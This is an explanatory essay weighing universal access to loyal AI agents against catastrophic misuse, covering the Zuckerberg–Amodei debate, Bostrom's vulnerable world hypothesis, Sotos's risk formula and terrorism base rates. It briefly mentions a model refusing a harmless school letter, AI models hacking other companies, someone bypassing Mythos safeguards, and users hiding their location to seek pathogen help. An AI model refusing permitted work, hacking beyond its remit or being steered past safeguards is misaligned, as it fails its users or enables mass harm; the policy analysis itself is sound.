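# Giving everyone a capable AI agent and the danger of catastrophic misuse by individuals

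## Why give everyone a capable agent, and what stands in the way

One proposal for governing artificial intelligence is to give every person a capable AI agent that works only for that person. Supporters expect this to make people richer and more inventive. They also offer a power-distributing rationale, arguing that if everyone commands a powerful system, no company, government or would-be ruler can use such systems to dominate the rest. But a few people would like to kill a great many others, and an agent that faithfully serves its user would help them too.

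### Agents, loyalty and open weights

An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. It may run on the same language model as a chatbot, but as Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent takes a goal from the user and picks the actions itself. For example, a chatbot drafts a travel itinerary, while an agent can also search the booking sites, compare prices with what the user is willing to pay, and buy the tickets with a stored card.

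A loyal agent pursues its user's interests rather than those of its maker or the state. The agents now on sale may not qualify. Amazon's shopping agent can buy goods from rival sites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, but Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose making developers fiduciaries, who, like trustees, must legally put their clients' interests first. Much of the work on loyal agents concerns commerce. For example, *Loyal Agents*, a joint project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, deals with agents that buy, negotiate and switch services for consumers.

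*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that agents run by platform companies would add to the power those companies already hold. One of the harms it lists is more assertive policing of what users do, which is also how a company would stop a user from building a weapon.

How much policing is possible depends on where the model runs. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, the numbers set during training, on its own servers, so it can refuse requests, keep records and cut people off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the maker's involvement. More than 270 companies and organizations have signed Microsoft's open letter in favour of such models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Even they concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

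Catastrophic misuse means a person or small group deliberately using AI to cause mass deaths or to disable systems on which many lives depend. The term does not cover fraud, harassment and everyday hacking, however common they become. It also does not cover cases in which an AI system acts against its user's wishes, a separate problem that writers on this subject often conflate with misuse.

### The case for wide access

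Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the case for distributing power. He calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that because people want incompatible things, a single superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would have to favour some people's values over others' and so could not be benevolent to everyone. Safety therefore has to come from people and institutions with competing interests holding each other in check, as in constitutional democracies, and he thinks they can only do that if they have comparable tools.

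Zuckerberg illustrates this with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better counsel than the other. He makes the same comparison for a business with sole use of superintelligence and for computer security.

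Zuckerberg also wants alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as intended, to serve each user's goals instead of the company's. He complains that a leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective school parents because it judged standardized testing unethical. He also argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralization and a loss of checks and balances. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for the leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In an interview, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were raising. He allows for "important legal and safety boundaries" on what an agent will do, but mentions them only in half a sentence.

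This argument depends heavily on courtroom procedure. Both sides speak before anything happens, a judge decides between them, and the loser can appeal. Equally good lawyers cancel each other out because the procedure forces them to face each other. A person who releases a pathogen meets no opponent until people are already ill, so even very good agents working for the victims start late. The thought experiment therefore applies fairly well to lawsuits, markets and elections, where there is some procedure for answering back, and much less well to an attack that is over before anyone can reply.

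Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, reached a similar position in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He compares today's AI systems with the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which were large, expensive and tied to the military. Hobbyists in 1970s California broke that pattern with small, cheap machines. AI is moving the other way because greater intelligence takes ever more computing power, and Barak worries that concentration of power could be the default path.

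Barak then responds to the objection that AI is too dangerous to leave in many hands. He agrees that the risks are real, but writes that governments have a long record of using threats, sometimes real ones, to take away people's freedoms. There were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorist organizations when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. In both cases, Barak argues, people saw in hindsight that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. He wants investment in safeguards and an empirical approach to both the risks and the methods, but he thinks pursuing perfect safety is hopeless and would destroy liberty.

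His main point, that a danger can be real and still serve as a pretext, is hard to deny. The precedents are weaker evidence on whether the trade is always a bad one, because in each of them the country survived and later had second thoughts.

### The case against

The opposite worry is older than any capable AI. In April 2000, Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn’t need us* by Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with those he expected in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were practically unobtainable, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to be large undertakings. He expected weapons based on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, and coined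 the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result. Self-replication added to the danger because an organism, unlike a bomb, can multiply. He said the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

The same article also contains the fear behind the case for distributing power. Joy quotes a passage in which Kaczynski predicts that ordinary people may keep control of a car or a personal computer while a tiny elite controls the large systems of machines. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but admitted to seeing some merit in the passage.

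Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, revived Joy's argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He grants that a superintelligent genius in everyone's pocket would be an amazing advance, but he worries about who would gain the ability to kill on a large scale. He argues that people who have that ability rarely have the motive. Somebody able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers may be able to carry out a school shooting, but not release a plague. An agent that could coach the loner through a long process, correcting mistakes along the way as technical support does, would provide a virologist's ability without changing the motive.

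Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely the instant it becomes widely possible. But the motive "only has to materialize once", and he considers the risk of a major attack serious across millions of people and a few years.

Amodei and Zuckerberg both rank domination as the greatest danger. Amodei writes that the use of AI to seize power should probably worry people substantially more than its use by individuals for destruction, and in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026 he again put authoritarian governments first and misuse second. The two executives disagree about who is likely to dominate, and about whether giving everyone a capable agent would prevent it.

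### Five premises

The conflict can be stated in five steps:

1. Wide access to capable agents protects people against domination.
2. Wide access reaches malicious people along with everyone else.
3. Some harms are too large to tolerate even once.
4. Preventing those harms requires someone to restrict agents.
5. Whoever restricts agents gains the power that wide access was supposed to deny.

Anyone who accepts all five premises must also accept that either some people will be able to cause a catastrophe or somebody will be able to control everyone else's agent. Avoiding both outcomes requires denying or weakening at least one premise.

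Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, disputes the claim that wide access protects against domination (premise 1). In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, Brandtzaeg (2026) argues that equal access to an agent does not give people equal power, because the companies that own the data centres will still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra computing power, which favours those with more money. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the rationale but doubts Meta as its advocate. In *Manifesto Destiny*, Frazier (2026) recalls that Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies and then dropped the scheme, and notes that fewer than 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools.

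Open weights would answer part of this objection, since nobody can switch off a model that people run on their own machines, but they would not answer Amodei's version of it. He writes in the Anthropic statement that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Letting the public download other models would not change that. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computers could come to outweigh everyone else combined. His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to keep most of it working on people's own goals, which makes the balance depend on a few very large firms.

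Few people deny that wide access would reach malicious people (premise 2), but they disagree about what those people would do with it. Amodei says the best objection he knows to his own position is that the people who would gain most from an agent's help are erratic, and few of them may have the patience for months of work. He adds that a biological attack might infect the attacker and offers none of the military-style fantasy that attracts many violent people. He thinks this is weak protection. Zuckerberg relies on it more, pointing out that people have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant issue.

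Zuckerberg concludes from this that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy". That policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that some harms are intolerable even once (premise 3). He also wants laboratories to keep reducing biological and chemical risks, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve cures faster, so he is not proposing simply to wait. But in *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a columnist for the technology newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that nobody can learn from and then correct, such as an engineered pandemic. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

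That objection is part of a broader one, that Zuckerberg has redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems they build. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made much the same complaint in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Those incidents are evidence about control, but they provide little evidence about malicious users. The objection about pandemics is more damaging here because it applies even if every agent does exactly what its user asks.

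The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, thinks restricting agents gains only a little time, which casts doubt on premise 4, that prevention requires someone to restrict them. Its example is Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that in April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organizations. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and recommends working instead on making systems sturdier and repairing them faster. The signatories of the Microsoft letter likewise argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

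Both arguments are mainly about software, which people can patch. Amodei's reply is about biology. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly weaponize a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to organize. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and asks for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. That is milder than a ban, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing.

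The remaining claim is that whoever restricts agents gains the power in question (premise 5). The Stimson Center supports it with an example from June 2026. After a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on the public version of Mythos, the White House barred all foreign nationals from both versions, and Anthropic withdrew them entirely because the rule was too complex to follow. Other countries also saw from this safety measure that Washington could cut them off at will.

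Zuckerberg's own plan also relies on deliberately unequal access to AI. He expects society to contain bad actors by making sure that police, soldiers and other defenders always have more computing power than the people they watch, and sometimes better models. When Zuckerberg made a similar case in an earlier defence of open-source AI, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that the most authoritarian states would probably use such models to entrench themselves.

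How much power a restriction confers must depend on how broad it is and who can challenge it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats both concentrated and widespread access as risky, and says the outcome depends on accountability, institutional limits and whether people can contest decisions. Amodei favours a narrow restriction. Claude has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and a separate program blocks output related to biological weapons. A company that refused only this kind of help would have little hold over its users' politics or business. But the program has to inspect the agent's output for every user to catch the rare dangerous case, and the company that runs it can change what it looks for.

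## How risk grows with the number of people who can cause a catastrophe

If a billion people have capable agents and only one in ten million of them wants to commit mass murder, there are still a hundred would-be murderers. Several writers have tried to work out what follows when so many people gain the means of mass killing, and the best-known attempt is a philosophical thought experiment.

### Easy nukes

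In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

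In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long because other physicists would have found it too, and governments could not have removed glass, metal and batteries from the economy. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, governments respond with paid informants, constant police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

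The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. It holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three parts:

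- States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every seriously illegal act.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Those few are the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom calls a technology a type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilization with it. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage a single use does. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

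Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, for example through better mental health care, would cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so he treats it as about equally likely that an average person could use it to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, and so on up to everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old figure and the new one, which is a small part of that range.

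He concludes that a general solution needs extremely effective preventive policing. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feed, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would also need global governance, because one state that refused to police its citizens would leave everyone else exposed. Since a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, the system would have to be in place beforehand, even if governments left it mostly switched off.

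Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a despot or an intolerant majority, and says he is leaving aside most of the arguments against it. Those arguments matter a great deal here because people who want to give everyone a capable agent want to prevent this kind of concentrated control.

### Hanson's doubts

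The economist Robin Hanson objected to this omission in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), when the paper first circulated. He argued that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government in extreme future scenarios should look just as hard for new dangers, and cited the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law. Unlikely but extreme scenarios that favour more government have to be weighed against those that favour less, which may be very hard.

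Hanson also doubted that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series that showed it, though people often claim that guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and hacking have this effect. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and found none.

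*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) recounts that William Leahy, the admiral who was US military chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was knowledgeable and had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis. But the bomb depended on physics that hardly anyone had suspected a few decades earlier, and no record of earlier bombs would have revealed it. Nielsen argues more generally that people usually find dangerous weapons by searching rather than by chance, and that better understanding helps them know where to search.

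So a flat trend is weak evidence about what will happen once capable agents give many more people access to expert understanding. But this reply only removes a reason for feeling safe, and doesn't show that a type-1 technology exists. Nielsen also describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such technologies are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and thinks there is a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. The reply also doesn't address Hanson's complaint about the dangers of strong government.

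### Sotos's formula

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, quantified the risk of individuals causing a catastrophe. He suggested that astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations because biotechnology destroys them.

Suppose that E people or organizations are able to end civilization, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any given year. The chance that a particular one of them does not do it this year is 1 − P. If they all act independently, the chance that none of them does it is 1 − P multiplied by itself E times. The chance that civilization survives for y years is then:

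C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the value of y at which C(y) equals one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so:

median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P) years

A civilization's median survival time depends only on the product of E, the number of people able to end it, and P, the probability that each of them does. If E grows tenfold, the median survival time falls by a factor of ten, unless P also falls by a factor of ten. The chance of survival halves with each median survival time that passes, so after 80 of them about one civilization in 10^24 is left.

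In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) applied the formula to the roughly 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, E × P would be 0.18 and the median survival time would be 3.8 years. Sotos also considered the possibility that an attacker would need $1 billion for staff and equipment as well as knowledge. He counted 2,755 people and families with that much money, which gives a median survival time of 251 years at the same odds.

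He then supposed that one of the 2,755 had a 15 percent chance per year instead. The median drops from 251 years to 4.2. That one billionaire adds as much risk as about 160,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance per year, so a group average can be badly wrong if it misses a few very dangerous members.

Before Sotos, Cooper (2013) argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that biotechnology could explain why we have found no aliens. In his account, any species able to reach space will almost immediately work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's formula, how soon that happens depends entirely on the number of people capable of it (E) and the probability that each of them does it in a given year (P). If only a hundred people were capable of it, at the same one-in-a-million odds, the median survival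 time would be about 7,000 years instead of 3.8. The formula is sound, but nobody has measured E or P.

Sotos's figure of 180,000 also looks too high in hindsight. With those inputs, civilization had only about a one in seven chance of lasting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. Its survival doesn't prove the figure wrong, partly because nobody would be here to discuss it if civilization had ended. But it is more likely that most people who publish on genetic techniques don't know how to make such a plague than that civilization was lucky. Sotos himself says that only people who know how should be counted, and he calls this part of his essay speculative.

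### Four assumptions

The formula assumes that attackers act independently. If two people each have a 10 percent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 19 percent if they act independently, but only 10 percent if they always act together. If one successful attack is enough to end civilization, assuming independence therefore overstates the risk from people who act together. But attackers can also influence each other in ways that raise the risk. Bostrom expects the first nuclear attack by an individual to give other people the idea, and a single leaked method could make thousands of people capable of an attack in the same week.

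It also assumes that P stays constant. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed list of people, and that totalitarian repression adds to it. If so, Bostrom's surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković's main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, which would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of effective surveillance. If surveillance stopped 95 percent of attacks, it would have to make would-be attackers twenty times more common to leave people no safer. If it stopped only half, a doubling would be enough.

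Sotos's third assumption is that anyone who creates the plague ends civilization with it. He defines P as the yearly chance of ending civilization, but in his examples he uses it as the chance of creating the plague. But real attackers can make a pathogen that does not spread, infect themselves before they are ready, or cause an outbreak that kills many people and then dies out.

Finally, the formula has no separate term for defences. It can only represent a good vaccine as a reduction in E, the number of people able to end civilization, as if the vaccine had taken away some people's skills. This is a serious gap for policy, because policymakers cannot use the formula to compare a vaccine with a police force or with an AI agent that refuses to help.

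### From users to attacks

Breaking the yearly risk into separate factors makes such comparisons possible:

attacks per year = users × share with intent × share who persist × share who succeed × share not stopped

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They are not estimates, and "succeed" means that the attack would work if nobody stopped it.

| Factor | Illustrative value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
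| People with a capable agent | 1 billion | 1 billion people |
| Share who intend mass killing in a given year | 1 in 10 million | 100 people |
| Share of those who persist | 10% | 10 people |
| Share of those who succeed | 1% | 0.1 attacks a year |
| Share not stopped by a barrier that stops 95% | 5% | 0.005 attacks a year |

The barrier reduces the average rate from one attack every ten years to one every 200 years, and the chance of at least one attack in a given decade from 63 percent to 5 percent. These results are very sensitive to the inputs. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. If the second row used one in a million, there would be one attack a year without the barrier and one every 20 years with it.

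Multiplying best guesses can also mislead because it ignores how uncertain each guess is. *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog post, describes a reanalysis of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several very uncertain factors. Using the best guess for each factor gave a chance of less than one in a million billion billion billion that humanity is alone in the galaxy. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in each factor, the chance rose to one in three.

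Suppose that intent, persistence and success could each be ten times higher or ten times lower than in the table, with even odds. Of the eight equally likely combinations, without a barrier, four produce at most one attack per century, three produce one a year, and one produces a hundred a year. The average is about 13 attacks a year, compared with the original best guess of 0.1. One person could correctly conclude from these numbers that the danger is probably negligible, and another that the expected harm is enormous.

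The factors also depend on the agent. Amodei worries that an agent that coaches a disturbed loner would raise both persistence and success. If it raised persistence from 10 to 30 percent and success from 1 to 5 percent, the table would give 1.5 attacks a year before the barrier and 0.075 after it. The barrier would do little more than cancel the uplift. Only experiments can determine how much uplift real systems give.

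Because the factors are multiplied together, a barrier that stops a given share of attacks reduces the risk equally at any stage. An agent could refuse to help, a company could check who its users are before giving them advanced biological tools, a DNA supplier could turn away a suspicious customer, or the police could arrest the plotter. Vaccines and clean indoor air could keep a release from becoming a pandemic. Two weaker barriers can also match one that stops 95 percent of attacks. If the first stops 80 percent and the second stops 75 percent of the rest, 5 percent get through, provided the people who get past the first are not unusually good at getting past the second. In practice the share would probably be higher, because both barriers tend to stop the same clumsy attackers.

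The burden a barrier places on innocent people depends heavily on where it is placed. Suppose a company monitors all billion users and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. It will flag about 100,000 innocent people to find at most 100 would-be killers. A DNA supplier that screens its orders only has to check the people who buy DNA.

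## How often individuals and small groups have sought mass deaths

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The history of terrorism suggests that far fewer people actually try to kill on a huge scale. But most terrorists lacked the means, and this history doesn't directly show how many others would have tried if mass killing had been easy.

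### What the databases count

The largest public record is the Global Terrorism Database, which lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles it from media reports. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the database records which of three criteria each attack meets: whether it had a political, economic, religious or social goal, whether the attacker meant to intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims, and whether it fell outside legitimate warfare. Someone who simply wants everyone dead fits these criteria badly, because no audience would be left to persuade.

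The database also leaves out plots that police break up or plotters abandon, so a group that tried for two years to grow a pathogen and then gave up would not appear in it. START (2020) warns that its counts are conservative in places such as Syria and Yemen, where unbiased media coverage is limited. START has since lost its funding for data collection, so the data end in 2020, before capable chatbots reached the public.

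Most of the attacks on the list killed few people or none. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, calculates from the database that about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11 percent in the United States killed anyone.

A separate Maryland database covers attempts by individuals and non-state groups to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, counts 581 attempts in it, of which 263 succeeded. The success rate was lower for biological weapons (26 of 130) and for people acting alone (21 of 82). He suspects that the database overstates the success rate, because failed attempts are easier to miss.

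He also cites a survey by Seth Carus of the US National Defense University. The survey covers bioterrorism and "biocrimes", the use of biological agents for ordinary crimes such as murder or extortion. By Righetti's count, it contains 14 cases from the twentieth century in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon, and eight in which they got one. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has killed more than five people with a biological weapon.

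### The Rajneeshees, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, carried out the largest biological attack in American history. They contaminated salad bars in the town of The Dalles with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. The group wanted to keep other voters at home so that its own candidates could win a county election. It only needed to make people ill, and nobody died because it had picked a germ that rarely kills healthy adults. The attack took modest skills, which the nurse who ran the commune's medical laboratory had. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the truth came out only a year later, when the commune was falling apart.

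Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted mass deaths. It had a great deal of money, university-trained scientists and several years in which the police largely left it alone. Even so, Righetti notes, it failed several times to make biological agents such as anthrax. Its efforts with botulinum toxin also failed, plausibly because its equipment was not sterile. The cult then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. By Amodei's count, the attack killed 14 people and injured hundreds. The toll would have been much higher if the cult had not made the sarin in a hurry, used an impure batch and released it crudely.

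Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had the skill that Aum lacked. The FBI concluded that he alone had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in the autumn of 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, he probably wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Investigators thought he wanted to revive support for a struggling vaccine programme. Some of the letters also told the reader to take penicillin, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person.

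In these cases, only one group wanted mass deaths, and it lacked the others' ability to handle a pathogen.

### Do capable people have less motive?

Amodei thinks this pattern is more than a coincidence. If people able to release a plague usually have too much to lose, ability and motive are negatively correlated, and AI could break that correlation. He also notes that neither Aum nor Ivins used a contagious agent, and thinks this was because even they could not make or obtain one.

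One objection is that the people AI would help most lack the patience for such an attack, or any interest in it. He answers that not every attacker is a disturbed loner, and that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 spent a great deal of time and effort on their attack. A loner's motives can also change for no reason, and advances in biology may one day let an attacker select victims by ancestry, which could attract people who would not want an indiscriminate plague.

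Righetti estimates that about half of plotters drop out each time the effort required doubles. He drew on past bomb and biological plots, and used data on diets and gym memberships as a sanity check. By this estimate, of those who put in one month, about 32 percent would still be going after three months, 8 percent after a year and 4 percent after two years. Biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, expected only about 1 percent to last two years.

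Plotters' impatience therefore offers real protection, but less when the work takes less time. On Righetti's figures, if an agent cut a year's work to three months, four times as many plotters would persist long enough to finish.

The supposed negative correlation between expertise and intent is less well supported. Righetti assumes the opposite for this kind of attack. He estimates that, among people able to make a dangerous virus, each year 0.3 in a million of those with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to use one as a weapon, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million of everyone else. Specialists are more likely to think of a pathogen in the first place, and someone who sees a 20 percent chance of success after three months is more likely to start than someone who sees a 1 percent chance after a year.

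These rates are based on very little evidence. One input, a review of past plots, found about two plotters with science degrees who might have switched to an epidemic agent had they been able to.

Amodei and Righetti could both be right, because Amodei means the wish to kill and Righetti means the decision to do it with a virus. But if people are more likely to try when they expect to succeed, an agent that improves their chances will also increase the number who try. Righetti's model allows for this by doubling the rates for non-specialists once AI can coach them.

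Organized groups have mostly avoided contagious pathogens. Righetti cites evidence that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax. A plausible reason is that an epidemic would also kill the people they claim to fight for. A person acting alone may have fewer people they want to protect.

### People who want everyone dead

In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, used the term "omnicidal agents" for people who would wipe out humanity if they could. They include believers who think this world has to end before a better one can begin, radical environmentalists who want to rid the planet of humans, people who think ending all life is the only way to end suffering, and people with a grudge against everybody.

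Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who murdered more than a dozen people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, had written in his journal that nobody should survive. The pair planned for about a year and meant to kill hundreds with bombs in the cafeteria, but the bombs failed to explode. Harris is close to the kind of attacker Amodei fears, a person with the motive but not the skill, except that Harris was also patient.

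Righetti estimated how many people would attempt an attack because of ideologies like these. He multiplied the number of people who hold any of three such ideologies by the share of people with other extreme beliefs who act violently on them. The result was between 0.00002 and 0.01 attempts per million people per year, a 500-fold range. He treats the estimate as a lower bound because ideology is only one source of intent.

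Even people who want to kill everyone would find it very hard to do. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, argue that terrorists are very unlikely to cause human extinction. But they point out that a group would not have to do all the killing itself, because it could sabotage the defences against some other catastrophe.

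### People who already have the means

Some people can already kill many others without help, and how rarely they do so is useful evidence. In March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators blamed the captain for a similar crash in Namibia in 2013, which killed 33. In several other cases, governments still disagree about whether a pilot crashed on purpose.

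As a rough guess, 250,000 people fly airliners for a living and one of them deliberately crashes a plane every five years. That is 0.8 per million pilots per year, nearly three times the rate Righetti assumes for specialist biologists. He thinks attempts at epidemic terrorism are probably more than ten times rarer than pilot suicides, mass shootings or serial killings.

Pilots are an imperfect guide to how often other people would seek mass deaths. Airlines screen them, which should make them safer than the general public, but a pilot needs only a few minutes of resolve, and a suicidal pilot may not care how many passengers die. The Germanwings crash also shows that a safeguard can give power to whoever controls it. Lubitz locked the captain out with a reinforced cockpit door, which airlines had installed after 2001 to stop hijackers.

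Hundreds of millions of drivers could steer a vehicle into a crowd, but for decades very few did. Then in July 2016 a man killed 86 people with a truck in Nice, and attackers in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona used the same method within little more than a year. A widely available means of killing can go almost unused for a long time until somebody demonstrates what it can do. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that people have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades and little trouble has resulted. Such a delay would be especially dangerous with a pathogen, because the first demonstration could be catastrophic.

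### What a clean record proves

No terrorist has ever started a deadly epidemic. After n years without an event of this kind, the 95 percent upper bound on its yearly probability is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The rule assumes that the probability is the same, p, every year. The chance of n years without an event is then (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−np) when p is small, and this falls to 5 percent when np is about 3.

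Scientists first announced in 2002 that they had built a virus from scratch. If the relevant record starts there, it is 24 years long, and the upper bound is 12.5 percent a year. Lowering the bound to 0.3 percent would take a record of 1,000 years without an event.

Counting people instead of years doesn't solve the problem. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently make a dangerous virus and overcome the practical obstacles to using it. If that number had held for ten years and none of them had tried, the upper bound would be 3 attempts in 890,000 person-years, or about 3.4 per million people per year. That is more than ten times the rate he assumes for specialists. If a billion people gained the same ability, the bound would allow about 3,400 attempts a year. Nobody expects anything like that many, but a clean record among a small group is very weak evidence about a group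 ten thousand times larger.

The calculation also assumes that any attempt would become public. Righetti counted about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is at least 30 times the rate of publicly known incidents. American police forces do not have to report every plot they stop, and they sometimes choose not to.

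AI companies can now see some attempts that no terrorism database would record. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Five is tiny compared with Claude's total number of users, but it includes only cases that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish. Hiding a country doesn't prove malice, since people in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude must hide their location to use it at all.

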